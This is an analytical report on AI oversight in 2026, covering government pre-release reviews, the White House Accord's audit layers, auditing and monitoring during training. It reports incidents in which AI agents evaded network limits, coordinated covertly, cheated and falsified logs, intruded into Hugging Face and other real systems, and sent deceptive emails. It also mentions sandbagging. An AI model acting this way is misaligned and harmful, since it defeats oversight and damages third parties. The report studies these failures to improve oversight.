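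The launch of GPT-5.6 prompted the government's response, not an incident involving the model. The legal basis was a request that OpenAI accepted. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, though OpenAI presented the arrangement as part of its regular engagement with the government. The think tank and several other critics describe the result as de facto licensing.

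The June order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not describe what they had produced. On 4 August officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would see the details.

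Some of them leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected accounts from people familiar with the briefing and from other press reports:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
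- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible. They are not asking for early versions.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

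The restriction on employees is the most surprising item, because it would limit internal deployment, at least for a month. But by then a developer may already have used the model internally for some time. Asking for launch-ready models makes sense, since tests on an early version can give misleading results, but it means that officials see the finished product and little of how the company made it. Leaving out open-weight models also excludes the Chinese systems that most worry US officials. Smaller American companies that release their weights fear that the omission will lead customers to prefer closed models the government appears to have approved.

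De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, but objects that a developer cannot tell whether its model will need one, when the 30 days start, what happens when they run out or how to appeal. The government could explain these rules and still keep its test methods secret. She points out that for decades the US government published the key lengths that brought an encryption product under export control while keeping its assessment methods classified.

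Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The White House has also declined to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement to settle a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

While officials were designing a review for finished models, a revealing failure was under way in OpenAI's internal training and testing. It involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. In a conference talk that Nolan describes, OpenAI security researchers Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton later traced the failure to early May. Agents in a security evaluation were struggling to complete their tasks under the normal limits and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software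 repository. The notes became a kind of message board, where agents shared progress and divided the work.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises the panel's account. Between May and July, agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the evaluations restarting.

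OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In late August, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Those two months provide evidence against both sides of the argument about oversight. An official watching OpenAI's network in May would have seen the same traffic and might well have misread it too, since OpenAI's engineers misread it despite knowing the system far better than any outsider. Live data is not enough if nobody can interpret it. But the audit did uncover the problem that casual observation had missed. If someone had been required to explain the traffic in May, or if OpenAI had run a similar audit every month, the company might have understood the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In the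 1977 Davis-Besse incident, people similarly saw the warning sign but did not connect it to the larger danger.

Executive Order 14409 did not require OpenAI to tell the government about the traffic. California's 15-day reporting rule would not have required a report in May or June either, because the 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI had not yet discovered this one.

The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. It also warned that present safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. The panel is right to caution against taking comfort from a near miss, though one incident is not enough to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

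### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations. In three cases, Claude models had got online from an outside firm's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic later identified a fourth case. That is roughly one incident for every 35,000 transcripts, which is too rare to find by reading a sample. A standing overseer could have asked every developer to search its records without waiting for a rival's disclosure.

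Meta disclosed a similar case the following week. An outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave Meta's model internet access. The model then broke into another firm's service and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

Britain's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests in July, including inventing fake identities and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring. An overseer that tests dangerous systems can itself cause an incident, so its tests need oversight too.

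Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to detect and report, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). By the time Anthropic described the case publicly in October, it had found other unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though no regulator had ordered it to.

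### The cryptography warnings

The last episode of the year also began with tests of unreleased models, but this time the developers understood what they had found. Public hints had appeared in July, when Anthropic said its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

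Private talks had started in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing faster than expected in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a similar account published by The New York Times on 3 December, in which the NSA also wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

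The NSA disputes these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). Private requests produce no order that a court or journalist could inspect, so outsiders have few ways to tell who is right.

The public warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics from current encryption, and eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

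Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm the situation with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the administration's "SI Force" on advanced AI, welcomed their cooperation and cited commitments they had made in an earlier White House Accord.

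Despite the confusion, this is the best example from 2026 of officials learning about a hazard during development. They had months to prepare, without an attack having to happen first. They got this warning because the companies were testing for this particular ability, recognised the result and chose to report it. OpenAI could not have given a similar warning about its agents in May, because its own staff had not understood what they were seeing.

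### Temporary measures and standing practice

The two measures that kept finished models from users each lasted less than three weeks. This somewhat supports the case for a flexible, event-driven approach. The government acted quickly, and when a restriction proved too broad or no longer necessary, officials removed it in days. Congress, by contrast, took eight years to fix a much smaller mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

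The government has continued to test models before release. VandeHei reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. The testing began as a reaction to Mythos, but it is now routine for the largest American developers, and each new model triggers it, even without a scandal. Regular contact between developers and intelligence officials also seems likely to continue, since both sides want it.

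But the practice is fragile because it depends on an executive order, voluntary agreements and the memory of what happened to Anthropic in June. A future president could end it by signing an order, as Trump ended Biden's reporting rules, or make it much harsher without changing any published text. It has no sunset clause to force a review, and Congress would struggle to conduct one while the framework is secret.

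The federal response is also mainly a check on releases. The Hugging Face incident happened during training and internal testing, and none of the federal measures gives officials a right to see what happens at those stages. The changes that most directly addressed the problem, such as Anthropic's search of its transcripts and its suspension of internet access, were voluntary, so companies can reverse them whenever they choose.

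| Government step | Trigger | Delay | Legal basis | Duration | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 5 May | Concern about powerful new models, including Mythos | About a month after Mythos | Voluntary agreements | Continuing | CAISI tests at five developers |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos | About two months | General presidential authority | In force | A classified hacking benchmark; NSA decides coverage |
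| Export controls, 12 June | Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Soon after launch | Probably export regulations | 19 days until access returned | Security commitments from Anthropic; a precedent |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Planned launch | None | Government request | 12 days | An example of official clearance before a broad launch |
| Secret framework, August | Deadline in the June order | 60 days | Voluntary participation | Continuing | Reviews of up to 30 days |
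| Reported cryptography requests, late 2026 | Developers' private findings | Weeks or months | Private request, which the NSA disputes | Unclear | Tighter control of findings; faster move to new encryption |

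## Which layers of oversight are proposed, and how do they work together?

The federal tests of 2026 mostly examine finished models. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also covers training. It sets out four layers of checks for each developer, so that one group may catch what another misses.

### The White House Accord

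"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. On the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He posted the two-page accord on Truth Social, his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

- The company runs controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
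- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Under the accord, companies "should" establish these layers, and the signatories committed to doing so, but the text creates no legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty and would not have to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which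 is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

Thirteen days earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in asking the Senate for much stricter oversight, with mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start", and its text acknowledges that Congress or regulators may later turn its steps into law. The accord also took effect without the months or years that legislation needs.

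Trump suggested at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Within a week he announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

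The SI Force's main addition so far is a timetable, which it agreed with the companies on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the companies must hire external auditors by 31 December. They must also form their internal teams by then, but face no penalty for being late, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have agreed what the auditors should check against.

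### When does another layer help?

If each of four layers misses 20% of problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss the same problem is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%. Out of 10,000 problems, 16 would get through, compared with 2,000 for a single layer.

Suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause makes all four layers miss the problem, and that they otherwise work as before. Together they then miss 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0016), or about 10.1% of problems. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause, so improving each layer slightly would barely reduce the total. The table compares some ways of improving the system.

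| Arrangement | Problems missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Four layers with unrelated mistakes | 16 |
| The same four, with a shared cause that blinds them all in 10% of cases | 1,014 |
| A fifth layer of the same quality, with the same blind spot | 1,003 |
| Four layers, with the shared cause halved to 5% of cases | 515 |
| A fifth layer that misses half of all problems but does not share the blind spot | 507 |

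A good fifth layer that depends on the same information as the other four catches only 11 more problems, while a mediocre one with its own sources catches about 507 more. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but the pattern holds whenever a shared cause makes all four layers miss a problem much more often than four unrelated mistakes do.

Layers of AI oversight could fail together for at least three likely reasons. The first is that they may all depend on information from the company. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until July. If an internal reviewer, an external auditor and a board committee had all relied on the engineers' reports, they would probably have repeated the mistake.

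A second cause of layers failing together is reliance on the same tests. Some frontier models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately perform badly on it, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. If every layer uses the same test and a model recognises it, the model can fool them all. The third cause is that the company pays its engineers, its internal reviewers and usually its external auditors, so all of them have a reason to avoid findings that would delay an important launch.

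More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of four layers wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and their errors are unrelated, about 18.5% of safe models will be flagged at least once. People may also check less carefully when they expect someone else to check after them.

### Checks inside the company

The teams that train and run a model usually have the first chance to notice a problem and can respond fastest, by removing a permission or stopping a job. But they are checking their own work, often against a deadline. Duball summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If the report is right, staff noticed the danger and the company did not act. The calculation above leaves out such failures because it counts a problem as caught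 once any layer has seen it.

Internal audit gives warnings another way to reach a company's board. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, so a manager who dislikes a finding cannot simply suppress it. The profession dates from the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how it might work at a frontier developer. The paper finds that outside checks have mostly covered particular abilities and safeguards, with little evidence that anyone examines how the organisation as a whole manages risk.

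The proposed layers are audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. In the earlier example of a model that switched off a tool recording its commands, model auditors would test whether the model tends to disable monitoring. Systems auditors would switch off a recording tool on purpose to see whether anyone noticed. Governance auditors would find out whom the engineer told and whether that person had the authority to suspend the model.

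Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but Gomez and colleagues rate them as the most expensive, the most likely to delay a release and the quickest to become outdated, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to examine. However, a governance audit can confirm that a company has a sensible procedure for stopping a dangerous model without showing whether a particular model is dangerous. Gomez and colleagues expect a combination to be the most robust, since controls at one level can compensate when those at another weaken.

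Audits are also difficult to time. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss three releases. They consider quarterly audits, rapid reviews when something changes, and continuous auditing. More frequent audits stay relevant but take more of developers' time.

Auditors also need access to logs, code and staff, and every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. A company could reduce this risk by giving only a few auditors access to its most sensitive material and limiting how long they can use it. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Such a team would still find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder.

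The board committee has more authority than the auditors, since directors can usually replace the chief executive. But it depends on the other layers for most of its information, and its members may not understand the technology well enough to notice what a report omits. Directors also generally owe their main duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests may differ from the public's when a delay would be expensive. A founder who controls most of the votes can replace the directors.

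### External auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see private information about training, computing use and the inner workings of models. They would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

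How much an audit can establish depends on how much the auditors must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
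- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation.
- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. It is not feasible yet either.

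The accord's broad wording allows an audit at any of these levels. If the auditors hired in December 2026 work at AAL-1, they will depend on what the company gives them, and so will share one of the main blind spots of the internal layers. AAL-2 would reduce this dependence without removing it, which could still help a lot. Nobody can yet do an AAL-4 audit, but in the Hugging Face case, an auditor who asked for the raw network records might have understood them before OpenAI did.

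An accurate audit can become misleading within days if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on and to treat the conclusion as expired when any of them changes. Auditors would study subjects that change slowly, such as safety culture, at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the systems that change fastest. This combines ongoing oversight with reviews triggered by events.

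Developers today often control when outside assessments happen, what they cover, and whether anyone publishes the results. To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditing firm. They also suggest experimenting with ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors and also meet regularly to develop safety standards, so an auditor might judge a client against standards that the client helped write.

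Auditors also need oversight, so Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a company could meet the SI Force's deadline by hiring a firm with little relevant experience. The companies had four weeks between agreeing the deadline and reaching it, and Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply of competent auditors as one of the main problems to solve.

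### Regulators, whistleblowers and public reporting

A public regulator doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and a law can let it demand records, impose fines or block a release. The accord gives no regulator any of these powers. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, two of them, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organisations to do the evaluations. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models from inside the companies. The public layer adds less if the regulator only reads a verifier's conclusions, because it will share the verifier's mistakes. The regulator therefore needs to repeat at least some of the tests itself.

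Regulators can also come under political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to a White House office. Political appointees may want to favour one company or punish another. An auditor chosen by a developer and a tester who answers to the White House at least have different reasons for bias, which is an argument for having both.

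Whistleblowers often have access to the same facts as the company's official reports, but they can pass on what those reports omit. The evidence behind the New York Times story on OpenAI included company emails. In May 2026, OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks before the public did. A reporting system that relied on the company to disclose incidents would have missed this one during those weeks.

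Employee reports are the kind of unreliable but separate source that improves the results most in the table above. They are unreliable because employees may fear for their jobs, and someone who sees only part of a project may misread it. None of the accord's four layers gives employees a way to report outside the company. A protected line to a regulator would be cheap to add, and it would also help when managers have ignored a warning.

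Public reporting lets people outside these arrangements look for mistakes. Some details have to stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power station. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or edited version to everyone else. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its secret framework for reviewing frontier models and called for officials to develop it openly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a review missed something important if they do not know what it was supposed to cover.

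### A warning system for the whole industry

All four layers of the accord belong to individual companies. Bank regulators learned from the 2008 financial crisis that checking each bank separately could miss a danger building up across all of them, such as the same risky assets on many balance sheets. Since then they have also looked for risks to the financial system as a whole, an approach called macroprudential regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for the models that developers use internally.

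In Mehta's scheme, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send reports to a government coordinator in a standard format. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass them to specialist groups that handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan ready in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network.

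The coordinator would also look for connections between companies. Developers may share training data, cloud suppliers, software tools and tests, so a fault at one can appear at others. If the same kind of jailbreak worked on models from two companies within a reporting period, the coordinator would treat that as a warning about the industry. In June 2026, when officials objected to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, the company replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. A coordinator with reports from every developer could have checked that claim before anyone decided to restrict only Anthropic.

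Mehta would adjust safety requirements using three measures. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. If a company connects an internal model to more of its systems, raising the model's reach from 0.2 to 0.6, the estimate triples and stricter controls apply. A model in complete isolation would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models.

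The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta's provisional access weights are 1.0 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary use from outside. If a fully independent team tests a model from outside for 100 hours, its work counts as 20 hours. The same time would count as 40 hours for a company team with full access but an independence weight of 0.4. Giving the independent team full access would raise its total to 100.

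The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. A poor score could lead to more testing, an independent audit or a slower rollout. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly, and relax in calmer periods.

Developers would have an incentive to improve their scores without making their models safer. Banks similarly lowered their own risk estimates by choosing favourable assumptions. Mehta proposes standard scoring rules and outside audits to limit this kind of manipulation. But standard rules bring back the danger Romano saw in Basel II, because every developer might neglect the same type of risk at once if the three measures overlooked it.

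Mehta acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison with banking. AI capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, and capabilities can change within weeks. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous system has spread. Mehta has not yet tried the scheme and proposes to begin with a voluntary pilot, including exercises that measure how quickly people respond to a simulated theft or a sudden jump in capabilities at several companies.

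A government could also misuse the coordinator to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. This worry is realistic in a country whose defence department was fighting one of the main developers in court in 2026. Mehta would restrict by law how officials could use the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the coordinator's powers expire unless legislators renewed them.

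## What can an overseer check while a model is being built?

Mehta's coordinator, like the accord's auditors, would need evidence from inside the developers, and much of that evidence exists before a model goes on sale. An overseer who finds a problem at release can delay the launch or ask for stronger safeguards, but can no longer change how the company trained the model or prevent anything the model has already done inside the company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must therefore also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

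Internal use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got round restrictions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not picked up. The company paused access, then wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. It then restored limited access. OpenAI handled the problem sensibly, but the process depended entirely on the company watching its own model carefully.

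The danger grows when a model helps to build its successor. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If a company uses a model with an undetected fault to grade a newer model's answers during training, the older model may reward the newer one for behaving the same way. The newer model could then learn the fault before the older one is reviewed at its release.

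### Gaps in the rules on internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules from 2025 treat internal deployment and found three kinds of gap. The rules are the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

The scope of the rules is often unclear. Under both state laws, a large developer is expected to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The federal bill bans deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that the company kept to itself.

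Assessments also happen at fixed points, while staff may change an internal model every day. The EU code asks for a new assessment after a material change, and the state laws let developers set their own criteria for reporting changes. In each case the company decides which changes count. If it reports only changes that raise a model's score on some test by at least 10%, ten successive gains of 5% would raise the score by 63% without a report. Comparing each version with the last assessed version, instead of the previous day's, would trigger a report after the second change.

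Lack of information is the hardest gap to close. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know the model exists. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Officials cannot enforce even a good definition of "extensive" use if they don't know how a company uses its models.

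Kwon and Casper suggest rules that depend on what a model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive systems or whether the company relies on its work. Such rules target the risk well, but officials would again have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

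### Six stages of one model

The model in the first section's example started training in January, went into internal use in June and reached customers in October. Suppose the company began planning it the previous autumn and spent May on reinforcement learning. An overseer could have used different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Evidence | How often to check | Who could check | Decisions it could change |
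|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, October to December | Expected size and abilities; security and testing plans | Once, then after any major change | A regulator or independent assessor | Whether to start, how large to make the run, how to protect it |
| Training, January to April | Computing records; saved copies of the model | Daily for computing, monthly for tests | Data-centre auditors; outside testers | Whether to continue; when to tighten security |
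| Reinforcement learning, May | Training tasks; the model's written reasoning; alerts | Continuously | The developer's monitoring staff; an overseer who reads alerts and samples | Which tasks to remove; whether to retrain |
| Internal deployment, June to September | Permissions, activity logs, staff reports | A review at the start, then continuously | Internal reviewers, auditors, a regulator | What the model may access; whether it may help build the next one |
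| Release, October | Final tests; the history of internal faults | Before each release | Outside testers | Launch date, safeguards, who gets access |
| Updates, from November | Differences from the last assessed version; misuse reports | After each significant change | The developer and auditors | Whether to restrict the model or restore an older version |

Changing course is easiest before training, but the evidence is weakest then because nobody can test the model yet. By October the evidence is much better, but changing course is harder because the company has customers waiting.

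### Notice and assessment before training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions to govern frontier AI and describes how checks before training could develop. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks grew, regulators could ask for an assessment covering the model's expected abilities and the company's plans to test it and protect it from theft. Independent assessors could comment on the plans or carry out the assessment themselves. Eventually a regulator might have to approve certain runs, as regulators already do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

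Even just requiring developers to give notice of a training run would help with the information gap, because an official who knows about a run in December can ask about the model in June. Belfield expects the extra work to be small, since companies already plan these runs carefully and each can manage only one or two a year. Requiring approval would be much more demanding, because a regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, using the developer's forecasts. The regulator could easily block a harmless run or approve a dangerous one.

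Belfield's scheme uses computing power to decide which training runs deserve attention, because a model's abilities are often unknown until training is over. The scheme assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms let companies get the same results with far less of it.

### Computing records and tests during training

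A dishonest company could notify the government of one training run and hide another. Belfield proposes giving auditors regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was doing.

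A large training run would be hard to hide in a complete record of chip use. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a run of 10^26 calculations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. But a developer with several hundred thousand chips serving customers could claim that 29,000 of them were doing ordinary work, so an auditor would sometimes need to know more than whether the chips were busy. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes research on chips that count their own calculations, and on secure logs of the main events in a training run, which would help an auditor check what kind of work the chips had done.

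Testers can examine checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes an early promise by OpenAI to test its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In a 120-day run at a steady rate, these tests might fall on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. The longest gap would be the last 60 days, when the model is most capable. Adding monthly tests would be a simple improvement.

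Outsiders can test a model while it is being built. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external testers had access to versions from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability at an early checkpoint may still gain that ability in later training or when someone gives it better tools.

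Tests on one model can also affect plans for another. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

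### Automated data feeds

During reinforcement learning, a model may take millions of actions that no person reads, so most monitoring has to be automatic. OpenAI's system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Other software monitors the model's internal state and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

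On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the work. Faster detection alone would have saved little time, and the company has since built a faster way to halt a run.

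An outside overseer could receive part of this data automatically. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends moving from point-in-time audits to continuous monitoring, including direct software connections to the systems involved. Sending every log to a regulator would be expensive and would tempt thieves. A smaller feed could report how much activity the company monitors, how many serious alerts it has had and how long each has stayed open. The company could keep the full records, and officials could ask for a random sample. If an alert stayed unexplained for a day, the feed could automatically notify someone outside the company.

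Officials also need to know that nobody has changed the records. During the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified their own activity logs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate system to record what each agent does. A company could also send the overseer a digital fingerprint of each day's log. If anyone later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not reveal events that the log had missed from the beginning.

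### Safety cases and the move to staff use

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. During research, models work in isolated environments because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff use removes much of that isolation and may give a model access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

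Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves in realistic conditions. After internal deployment, it monitors all staff use of frontier models. Before release, it reviews the alerts from internal deployment to check whether the model's behaviour has changed, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

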